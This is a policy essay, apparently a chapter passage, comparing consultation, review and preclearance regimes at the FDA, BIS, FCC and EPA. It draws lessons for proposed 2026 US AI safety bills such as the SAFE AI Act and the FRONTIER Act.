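Officials can influence a product's release without testing it by consulting the developer beforehand, in an exchange of views that binds neither side. A consultation usually produces a letter or a record of a meeting rather than the findings about what the product can do that testing would provide. Consultation is also weaker than review, because the government cannot block the release by objecting. Officials who still have doubts can only try to persuade the developer or use another power their agency already has.

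Companies often ask an agency for advice because it also has some other power over them. A drug company consults the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because it will later need the agency's approval, and an exporter consults BIS, the export-control agency, because it may need a licence.

### Advice before a drug trial

Approval of a new drug depends heavily on large clinical trials. A company that measures the wrong outcome or enrols the wrong patients may not find out until it has spent years on the trial. Companies therefore often meet the FDA before the main trials begin, typically after the second of the three phases of human testing. The FDA must meet a company to discuss the design of these trials if the company makes a reasonable written request, according to the FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018).

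The company can then request a special protocol assessment, which is firmer than advice. Before a trial starts, the company sends the FDA its full plan and specific questions, and the agency tries to respond within 45 days. The FDA concentrates on the parts of the plan that matter most for approval, including who can take part, what doses they receive, which outcomes the trial measures and how the company will analyse the results.

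If the FDA agrees to these parts, it does so in writing. Once the trial has begun, the agency can change its position only if the company consents in writing or a senior official finds a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness. The company can start the trial even if the FDA has refused to agree to the plan, and the agency will still consider the results. But if the company departs substantially from a plan the FDA has accepted, it loses the protection of the agreement.

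This advice partly binds the FDA. The agency gives up some of its freedom to criticise the trial's design, but it doesn't promise to approve the drug, which may not work. Even this limited promise has caused some unease. Pink Sheet's *FDA Says "Agreement" Does Not Have To Be Holy Grail* (2009) reported that the next renewal of the programme might play down the idea that the assessment was an "agreement".

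The FDA's drug centre issued more than 1,000 of these agreements between 1997 and 2016 and rescinded fewer than 1 per cent. It rescinded one for ANCHOR, a trial by the drug company Amarin, after it stopped accepting lower levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, as evidence that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk, Pink Sheet later reported. An AI agency that agreed in advance which safety tests would be enough would probably face this problem more often, because a new model can make a test obsolete within months.

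### Asking BIS about an export

The advice exporters get is less binding on the government. A company can ask BIS in writing whether a particular export needs a licence and whether the bureau would be likely to grant one. It must describe the product, the other parties and the intended use in enough detail for officials to check how export law classifies the product. BIS replies with an "advisory opinion", but under its regulations these opinions "do not bind BIS to issuing a license in the future". The company also cannot cite an opinion as proof that the product is outside another agency's export controls.

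Companies can still learn from opinions they never asked for, because BIS publishes some that may interest the public, with identifying details removed where necessary. BIS's *Advisory Opinions* lists two on cloud computing, from 2009 and 2011, and one from 2023 on how the bureau interprets the word "gene" in one of its controls. Such opinions show an industry how officials interpret an old rule for a new technology, well before anyone rewrites the rule.

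### How the FDA consults on genetically modified foods

The FDA's programme for foods from genetically modified plants is a closer precedent for AI, because most of these foods need no approval before they go on sale. US law prohibits the sale of unsafe food but requires advance approval only for some substances, such as food additives. An ingredient that is "generally recognized as safe" doesn't count as an additive. In a 1992 policy statement, the FDA presumed that genetic material transferred into a plant met this standard. It also expected few problems with proteins produced by the new genes if the proteins resembled substances already common in food.

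The FDA nevertheless considered it prudent for developers to consult it first. The biotechnology company Calgene consulted it about the Flavr Savr tomato, which contained a gene for resistance to two antibiotics used in medicine. The gene raised questions that the FDA had never considered in the context of food safety. The consultation led Calgene into a compulsory approval process, in which it formally petitioned the FDA to approve the enzyme the gene produces as a food additive. The FDA granted the petition in 1994, according to its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001).

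Most consultations are simpler. The FDA (1997) set out the procedure in guidance it first issued in 1996. A developer can start with an early meeting where officials explain what data they would want to see. When the developer thinks it has enough evidence that the food is safe and lawful, it sends a summary. The summary covers where the new genes came from and what they do, how much of any new substance the plant contains, and whether that substance might be toxic or cause allergies. It also compares the food's nutrients and natural toxins with those of the conventional variety.

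A team of FDA scientists, usually including a molecular biologist, a chemist and a toxicologist, then reviews the developer's submission. Within four weeks, the team's chair asks the members whether the developer has missed anything. The team can request more information or a meeting with the company's scientists. The FDA estimates that the paperwork takes a developer about 150 hours, not counting the underlying research.

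The team of scientists checks only whether any unresolved problem would force the FDA to take legal action if the food went on sale. They do not repeat the developer's experiments, and the agency says it "does not conduct a comprehensive scientific review" of the data.

When the FDA has no further questions about the developer's assessment, it sends a closing letter saying so and reminding the developer that it remains legally responsible for the safety of the food. The letter is not an approval or a certification that the food is safe. The agency publishes the letter along with a memo describing the information it received.

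The FDA had completed more than 45 of these consultations by January 2001. The total was 184 by March 2019, according to the law firm blog Daily Intake, and about 200 by September 2025, according to the American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025).

### Why developers almost always take part

The FDA's consultation programme for genetically modified food is voluntary, but in 2001 the agency believed that every developer selling such food in the United States had consulted it first. The seed association's more recent estimate is "nearly all".

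Developers consult the FDA partly because it has strong powers over food already on the market. It can seize unlawful food and ask a court to stop a company from selling it, and the company may face criminal prosecution. A developer that skips the consultation risks learning about the agency's doubts after farmers have planted the crop. Consulting also costs little compared with developing a new variety. The biotechnology industry group BIO (2017) told the FDA that its members did not find the requests for information unduly burdensome.

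The closing letter also has commercial value. As ASTA points out, engaging with the FDA can reassure the companies that buy and process a crop, and the agency's reputation gives the product some credibility abroad. Customers may therefore come to expect the letter even though the law doesn't require it.

According to the FDA, developers also did not sell foods that went through the programme until they had resolved the agency's safety questions. The consultation therefore delayed sales in practice much as a compulsory approval would have, even though developers were formally free to start selling sooner.

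### The compulsory notice that the FDA never adopted

The FDA nearly made part of the process compulsory. In January 2001 it proposed requiring developers to submit safety data at least 120 days before selling a genetically modified food. The agency would have replied that it had no questions, that it needed more time, or that the submission did not provide an adequate basis for the developer's conclusions. Early consultation would have remained voluntary.

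The agency had two main reasons. The first was public concern. After three public meetings, it received more than 35,000 written comments, and some people doubted that firms would keep coming forward voluntarily. The second was that developers could now take genes from almost any organism, so future foods were more likely to contain unfamiliar substances that needed approval as additives.

The food retailers' association FMI (2001) described the proposal as formalising the existing process. The campaign group Environmental Defense objected to it for that reason, complaining that the FDA was asking only for notification, "not true regulatory review", and would not make companies show that their foods were safe before sale.

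Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that the FDA had still not finalised the rule by July 2008 because it believed voluntary notice was sufficient. The FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* still describes the programme as voluntary. High participation had weakened the argument for a mandatory rule, which would have changed little for companies that already consulted.

But a compulsory rule is aimed mainly at companies that don't take part, including those that fail to do so by mistake. *Rule on genetically engineered food stalled at FDA*, by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, gives the example of Monsanto, which may have inadvertently marketed a variety of genetically modified canola without consulting the FDA. That would have violated the proposed rule.

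### Is the FDA's advice thorough enough?

CSPI also argued that the consultations were too shallow. Its review of the programme found that developers' summaries often left out necessary statistical analyses and that developers did not always use the best available tests for allergies. Some safety tests used a version of the new protein that might have differed from the one in the plant. In CSPI's view, the FDA had "merely summarized" each developer's analysis for the public without producing its own safety assessment. Making consultation compulsory would not have fixed these problems, so CSPI wanted compulsory approval.

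Defenders of the FDA's programme can point out that the agency reported in 2001, after its public meetings, that no new scientific information had emerged to cast doubt on the safety of the genetically modified foods then on sale. In a statement that ABLE reposted as *US FDA's senior officials express importance of plant biotechnology consultation program*, senior officials also stressed the individual advice that developers get from the agency's experts. Such advice may lead a company to fix or drop a bad product before it submits a summary.

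But a clean record doesn't prove that the FDA would catch a dangerous food. Most consultations have been about widely grown crops that developers had not altered for nutritional reasons. If nearly all of these crops were harmless to begin with, even a superficial check would have produced the same record. The critics have shown that the FDA sometimes relied on weak evidence, but they haven't shown that this harmed anyone.

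The agency has adjusted the programme with experience. In 2006 it added an early consultation on new proteins in plants still in field trials, because small amounts could get into the food supply before the developer had finished the crop. In 2024 it gave developers of some gene-edited plants the option of a single meeting instead of a full consultation, if their changes are unlikely to raise safety questions. The meeting usually lasts about 90 minutes, and the developer doesn't receive a closing letter. The FDA still recommends a full consultation if, for example, the edit could increase toxins or create something similar to a known allergen.

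### What consultation could look like for AI

An AI agency could copy much of this design. Developers would discuss their testing plans early, submit a summary of their risk assessment before release and answer officials' questions. The agency would then publish a closing letter that left responsibility with the developer. It could reserve the full process for models with significant new capabilities and hold a short meeting about minor updates. It could also ask developers to consult it before they test or use a powerful model internally, as in the early consultation for field trials, because accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in can happen before release.

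The design would be harder to copy in the United States than in the EU. Companies take the FDA's questions seriously because the agency can act against unsafe food, but no federal statute gives an American agency comparable authority over unsafe AI models in general. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw models, so developers there have more reason to resolve officials' doubts before launch.

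### Choosing early users together

Consultation is harder to define when officials help make the decision they are advising on. For example, the June 2026 executive order invites developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" that will receive certain models early. Officials who help select those partners may be doing more than giving advice.

Whether consultation gives officials a veto depends on what happens when they and the developer disagree. Suppose a developer shows officials a list of 20 companies that would get access to its model, and the officials warn that one has poor security. If the developer can keep that company on the list and continue the arrangement, the officials have only given advice, even if the developer follows it. If a company gets access only when both sides agree, the officials have a veto. For a company they reject, the effect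 is the same as preclearance, because it can't use the model until the government approves.

The arrangement may still be voluntary in law, since the developer can leave it, and in that respect it differs from a statutory preclearance rule. But officials still have a veto over the release while the developer stays in the arrangement. It is consultation only if the developer can reject the officials' choice without having to leave or lose something else it needs from the government.

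Joint selection also lacks two protections found in the FDA's programmes. One is that a drug company with a special protocol agreement can hold the agency to most of what it has accepted. The June 2026 order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so it gives no comparable assurance to a developer that accepts officials' preferences.

The other protection is openness. The FDA publishes the letters that close its consultations on genetically modified foods, and each letter concerns a product whose developer took part. A decision about early access to an AI model also affects companies that had no part in the discussion. A hospital network or software firm left off the access list might never learn that officials had opposed including it.

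## Review, where silence lets the release go ahead

Officials who consult a developer can only try to persuade it. Review also lets them object, but if they haven't done so by a deadline, the release may go ahead. Developers can therefore plan around that date, while the agency is under pressure to finish by then.

### What starts and stops the clock

A review can take longer than the number of days stated in the law, because an agency may not start counting until it considers the application complete. Some laws also let officials extend the wait. For example, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information during that time, the companies must wait until 30 days after they have supplied it, and collecting the documents can take months.

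Review puts most of the burden of proof on the government, which needs a reason to object, while preclearance requires the developer to show that its product deserves approval. The difference shrinks if the law counts missing information as a reason to object. An AI agency with that power could block a model because the developer's tests had not ruled out that it could give serious help with biological weapons. Several companies were unable to rule this out for their own models in 2025.

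The effect of an objection also varies. To stop a deal, US merger officials generally have to persuade a court with evidence, whereas the FDA can stop a drug trial with its own order. An agency that has to go to court will probably object less often, and a developer that knows this has less reason to make concessions.

### Thirty days before a drug trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the FDA an "investigational new drug application". The application describes the results of animal tests, how the company makes the drug and how it will run the trial. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which is an order to delay or suspend a trial.

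For a first trial in humans, the FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It can also do so if the investigators are unqualified, if the brochure they rely on is misleading, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risks. In later phases, it can also impose a hold if the trial's design clearly cannot meet its objectives. A hold can be partial, for example allowing a low dose but forbidding a higher one.

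Holds are uncommon. Lapteva and Pariser, two FDA scientists, examined about 1,400 new applications from 2013 and found that the agency had put roughly 9 per cent on hold. That figure understates the FDA's influence, because officials normally try to settle a problem with the company before ordering a hold. If a company lowers its starting dose on day 25 to satisfy them, its application isn't counted as a hold.

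After a hold, the company sends the FDA its answer, and the agency is supposed to reply within 30 days. If it doesn't, the trial still cannot start, whereas silence before a hold would have let it go ahead. A drug trial therefore begins under review and moves to something like preclearance once officials object. This way, most companies avoid a long wait, and the FDA doesn't have to settle every hard case in a month.

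The FDA can also halt a trial that is already running. In July 2016 it halted a trial of a leukaemia treatment that Juno Therapeutics made from patients' own immune cells, after several patients had died of swelling in the brain. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had added to the treatment, and within a week the FDA let the trial resume without that drug. Two more patients died of brain swelling that November, and Juno later abandoned the treatment. The FDA had stopped the trial quickly, but it relied on an explanation that proved incomplete at best when it let the trial resume. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake with a developer's first account of why a model misbehaved.

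Thirty days is enough for drug trials partly because they start small. A first trial may involve a few dozen people, and the company needs further trials before it can apply to sell the drug, so an error by the FDA at this stage harms relatively few people. (From 1938 to 1962, US law applied a similar rule to the sale of new drugs, with a 60-day period.) An AI model can reach millions of people on the first day of its general release. The closest equivalent to a first trial would be the limited preview that developers give to chosen partners. A 30-day review before the preview and another before general release would resemble the drug system more closely than a single review at the end.

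### Automatic grants and Team Telecom

A telephone company that wants to carry calls between the United States and other countries needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). For a routine application, the FCC publishes a notice, and the authorisation takes effect 14 days later unless the FCC has taken the case off this fast track. Many transfers of domestic phone companies go through the same way on the 31st day. The company gets its licence through the regulator's silence, though the FCC can later revoke it.

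If a foreign investor holds 10 per cent or more of the company, the FCC generally sends the application to a group of security officials known as Team Telecom. They consider, for example, whether a foreign government could use the company to spy on American calls.

Team Telecom had no deadline for most of its history. China Mobile's American subsidiary applied in 2011, and officials didn't recommend refusing the application until 2018. The FCC refused it in 2019.

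President Trump gave the group a formal structure and a timetable in April 2020, through Executive Order 13913. The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security are its other members. They have 120 days for an initial review. If standard conditions would not deal with the risk, they can take another 90 days for a second assessment. The committee then tells the FCC whether to grant the application, grant it with conditions or refuse it.

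Applicants have often waited much longer than 120 days after filing. The 120 days begin only when the committee's chair decides that the applicant has fully answered its questions, and officials may send several rounds of questions first. A company can therefore wait most of a year even when the committee meets its deadline. The FCC later adopted standard questions for applicants to answer at the outset, which should remove some of this delay.

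The timetable also sets no default outcome for a missed deadline. After the 120 or 90 days run out, the application is still pending, and the company cannot begin service until the FCC acts. For companies with significant foreign owners, this is preclearance with a target date. An AI law could accidentally require preclearance too if it gave evaluators a deadline but didn't say what happens when they miss it.

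The two-track system is worth copying, though. Most applications go through automatically, and the riskier ones, identified by a simple fact about ownership, go to specialists. An AI agency would have more trouble choosing a criterion, since a model's dangerous abilities are harder to establish than a shareholder's nationality.

### The AI Safety Board bill

One 2026 AI bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to a model before the developer released it. Opponents blocked the bill in the Senate on 29 September.

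The 45-day period would have addressed a weakness of voluntary testing, which is that the developer decides how long evaluators get. It is also longer than the 30-day maximum in the June 2026 executive order.

But the power to access a model is separate from the power to object to its release. Suppose the board discovers on day 40 that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The board can stop the release if it has the power to object, but if it has only access, it can only warn the developer, who may still release the model on day 46. A law that grants only access would amount to compulsory testing with a waiting period, which is weaker than review.

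### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November 2026. They published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. A discussion draft invites comments before its sponsors introduce a bill.

The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public or internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the strongest of three major bills then before Congress.

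Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act instead gives the Secretary a power to block, which implies that a model meeting the standards may be released if the Secretary does nothing. That makes it closer to review than to preclearance. But if evaluators could take as long as they liked over tests required before release, an unfinished test would hold a model back as effectively as a refusal, and the distinction would disappear.

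The draft would also let CAISI regulate development before release, by requiring companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, the Secretary could therefore halt a model but would have few new ways to learn that it posed such a danger.

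### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act has got slightly further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, which IAPP's *A view from DC* observed was "not one of pre-market review or licensing", because it relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over a release.

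The same is largely true of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A developer of a frontier model, which the bill defines as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks before or upon release, with no waiting period. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops or deploys a frontier model. The statement contains little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it. Both duties are therefore notification under the five-question test, although the second resembles a licence.

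Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license auditors and could revoke their licences. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would each have to hire one of these auditors, called an "independent verification organisation". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds.

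An auditor would assess whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would cover internal use as well as public releases, and the auditor would have to report at least every six months. The auditor would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. This is a clear improvement on the Joint Commitment, which lets auditors report only to a company's board.

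If the auditor finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about it. The auditor then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The company must send this opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report, but the bill doesn't stop the company from releasing the model in the meantime. The company can also disagree with the auditor and carry on, as long as it discloses the disagreement.

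The auditors have mixed incentives. The developer chooses and pays them, although they must show they are independent of the AI industry. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives it a strong reason to record its doubts. But it is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so victims could rarely sue it for careless work.

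The Under Secretary has 180 days to write rules for auditors, and companies do not have to hire one until a year after the first auditor with capacity for a client gets its licence. If officials took the full 180 days and licensed such an auditor on the last one, the first compulsory assessments could be about 18 months away.

### How an emergency order would work

The July bill's strongest power would take effect as soon as the bill became law. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and uses the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53.

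The Secretary would start by issuing a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Before the order, the developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. Suppose the Secretary serves an order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer makes the request on the last day, the Secretary has until 10 April to decide.

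The provisional order lapses no later than 15 April, 45 days after it began. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before then. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. If the Secretary misses the April deadline, the developer may continue, and the Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

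Silence therefore favours the developer even after the government has intervened. Under a clinical hold, by contrast, a trial stays suspended until the FDA lifts the hold. The FRONTIER Act's version protects companies from an order that officials have forgotten or can no longer justify, but it could also let a dangerous model return because an overworked department failed to finish its paperwork.

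An order is hard to challenge or defy while it is in force. Courts generally cannot review a provisional order until the final order is issued, except on constitutional grounds. A violation can cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary still needs to know about the danger. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers have to hire these auditors. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that nothing obliges the Secretary to act on a referral, and that the bill gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents when an incident report is vague.

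The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised restrictions. It could also leave the government worse off if the procedure proved too slow or the courts struck it down, because officials couldn't fall back on an older statute for the same purpose. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) made a similar complaint about a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, arguing that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

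### Changes to the bill since July

The Hugging Face break-in became public just before the bill was introduced, and some of the bill's supporters soon wanted it to go further. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September committee session and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Trahan has since produced a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July text would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the SAFE AI and MONITOR drafts. Trahan's revision still relies on private auditors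 and sets no binding federal safety standards, but Hashim and colleagues say it would give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | If the government says nothing | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model | When it would start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | A model that meets the standards can apparently go ahead | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary, before release or by emergency order | Emergency orders almost at once; most measures after 18 months |
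| FRONTIER Act, July text | Release may go ahead | Licensed private auditors, for the largest developers | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Emergency orders on enactment; safety frameworks after a year; auditors later |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release can apparently go ahead | Private auditors | The government, if it considers a model dangerous | No dates reported |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Both will expire if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

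In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a Reuters story.

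### Objecting before release and halting afterwards

Politicians use "block" for two different powers. One is a power to object, which gives officials time to examine a model before anyone outside the company can use it. The other is a power to issue emergency orders. Officials can issue one at any time, including before release, but companies don't have to delay a release while officials decide whether to do so. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill that would create emergency powers, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to act against potentially catastrophic systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

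The two powers usually require different evidence. Under a well-designed review, officials could object because a developer had left an important question unanswered. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require a judgement that catastrophe is present or impending. Many worrying models would meet the first standard but not the second. If testers found that a model sometimes helped with a dangerous virus but couldn't tell how much difference it made, officials would have good grounds for asking the developer to wait but weak grounds for declaring an emergency.

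An emergency order would also do little about open weights that third parties had already downloaded. An order under the July bill covers modified copies of a model but binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

Emergency orders have the advantage for models that a company uses only internally, because a review that starts when a developer announces a release would never examine them. The FRONTIER Act's orders can restrict internal use. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use begins, so of the two, only it would give officials a regular chance to find a problem before the company's staff used the model.

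## Preclearance, where silence keeps the release on hold

Congress has replaced review with preclearance for drugs, medical devices and new chemicals. Companies submitted much the same paperwork after each change, but an unanswered application now kept the product off the market.

### The 1938 drug law and thalidomide

Before 1938, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without telling any federal agency. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for throat infections, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and killed more than 100 people, according to Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024).

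Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the next year. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it didn't need the agency's approval. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the FDA postponed that date, to the 180th day at the latest, or refused the application after offering the company a hearing.

Officials also had a simpler way to gain time, because the review period did not start until an application was complete. By the end of January 1956, companies had submitted 10,350 applications, according to *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* by Smith, who headed the FDA branch that handled them. Of these, 7,365 had taken effect, about 1,800 were incomplete, and some 500 had been withdrawn, usually because the FDA thought the company had not shown that the drug was safe. Smith's breakdown has no separate category for outright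 refusals.

Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month when she received the William S. Merrell Company's application to sell thalidomide in America in September 1960. The sedative was already on sale in West Germany and Britain. Kelsey thought the safety evidence was thin. Shortly before the 60-day review period ran out, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. The company sent more data, which started a new 60-day period, and she found that data inadequate too.

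In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking the drug and asked Merrell about it. In May she asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted the FDA about 50 times to hurry the decision. Late that year, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe malformations in babies. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, the drug harmed at least 10,000 children.

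The FDA had no power of approval at the time, although people often cite this case as a triumph of government approval. The company could sell the drug if officials didn't object within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep finding reasons to restart the clock. A less stubborn official, or one with more applications to review, could easily have let the drug through. For most of that time, Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects. She had noticed only that the evidence was too weak, and the delay gave doctors abroad time to discover the harm. An AI regulator could not count on a warning from abroad if a developer planned to release its model everywhere on the same day.

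The delay didn't protect everyone in the United States. Merrell had already given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical investigation, which the law allowed before an application took effect. Salvador puts the number of affected American births at 17. A preclearance law that covered only general release could leave the same gap for limited previews of AI models.

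### What Congress changed in 1962

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* reversed the default by barring the sale of any new drug without an FDA approval in effect. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, or longer if both sides agreed. If the company asked for a hearing within 30 days, the hearing had to begin within the next 90. These deadlines bound the FDA, but if it missed one, the drug still could not be sold without approval.

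After the amendments, a tired or overworked official could no longer approve a drug by doing nothing. This mattered more than the longer deadline. Salvador describes the amendments as giving the FDA 180 days to refuse a drug instead of 60, which understates the change, since officials could already postpone a decision to the 180th day.

Congress also told the FDA to refuse any drug that lacked "substantial evidence" that it worked. The amendments defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations," including clinical investigations, by qualified experts. The FDA also had to refuse a drug if the test results showed that it was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe, so unclear evidence on safety counted against the company. A company could challenge a refusal in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

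The amendments also covered drug trials like Merrell's "investigation." The FDA could now require a company to submit reports of animal tests before giving a drug to patients, keep records, and have doctors supervise the treatment. Doctors generally had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent.

### Medical devices and chemicals

The "premarket notification" for medical devices is now a form of preclearance, despite its name. Under a 1976 law, a company had to notify the FDA 90 days before selling certain devices and could start selling when the 90 days were up unless the agency objected. Since 1990, it has had to wait for an FDA order clearing the device.

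To get clearance, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same purpose, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Most companies can show this without a clinical trial, which makes clearance much cheaper than drug approval.

When a regulator clears each product by comparing it with an earlier one, small differences can add up. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the chain of comparisons behind a hip implant that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010. The chain goes back through 95 devices and more than five decades. An AI agency would be tempted to use the same shortcut, because developers update their models often and each version resembles the last. After ten updates, however, the newest model could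 have abilities that nobody had tested from scratch. The agency could avoid this by requiring a full set of tests after a certain number of updates or a certain gain in ability.

Chemical regulation followed the same course. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical, and it could normally begin if the agency took no action. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical before production starts. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the decision.

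The GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had finished fewer than 10 per cent of these reviews within the 90-day deadline between 2017 and 2022, which it blamed partly on poor workforce planning. Refunding the fee does little to make up for a lost year of sales, so companies depend on the agency having enough money to finish reviews on time.

### What approval costs and what it catches

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the 1962 amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model of drug innovation from the earlier years, and it predicted almost no decline, so he attributed the fall to the amendments. He estimated that patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10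 per cent tax on all their drug purchases.

His critics replied that other things had changed at the same time. Innovation also slowed in Britain, which didn't require companies to prove that drugs worked until the 1970s. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the two countries in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) and found that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, regulation may explain a large part of the American decline, but Peltzman was wrong to attribute nearly all of the decline to it.

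Counting new drugs also gives a useless drug the same weight as a cure. After 1962 the FDA, with help from the National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had dealt with about 3,400 products and found 1,051 ineffective. If a similar share of the "lost" drugs would have been useless, patients lost much less than the count suggests. Peltzman had tried to allow for this by studying whether demand for new drugs fell as doctors gained experience with them. That method assumes doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug works, which is often very hard without a controlled trial.

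The median FDA review fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose, according to figures Salvador cites. A 1992 law helped speed up reviews by letting the FDA charge companies fees to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety.

These targets may have led to more safety problems. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a target date with drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates were very imprecise because few drugs had such problems.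 For withdrawals, the data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to 27.8 times the odds.

FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. The researchers corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion, and Carpenter and other colleagues again found a link in 2012, so the exact size of the effect is doubtful. Because these target dates never made approval automatic, the study is still a useful warning that officials under pressure to decide by a certain date may hurry even when the law lets them keep a product off the market.

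The drug evidence supports the conclusion that approval removed many products that didn't work and slowed or prevented some that did. It doesn't settle whether patients were better off on balance. Harm from approving a bad drug is also easier to see than harm from delaying a good one. The families of thalidomide victims knew what had happened to them, but a patient who dies because a good drug is two years late rarely knows that the drug exists. An AI agency would face the same imbalance, and it would probably err towards refusal after any public disaster.

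### The idea of an "FDA for AI"

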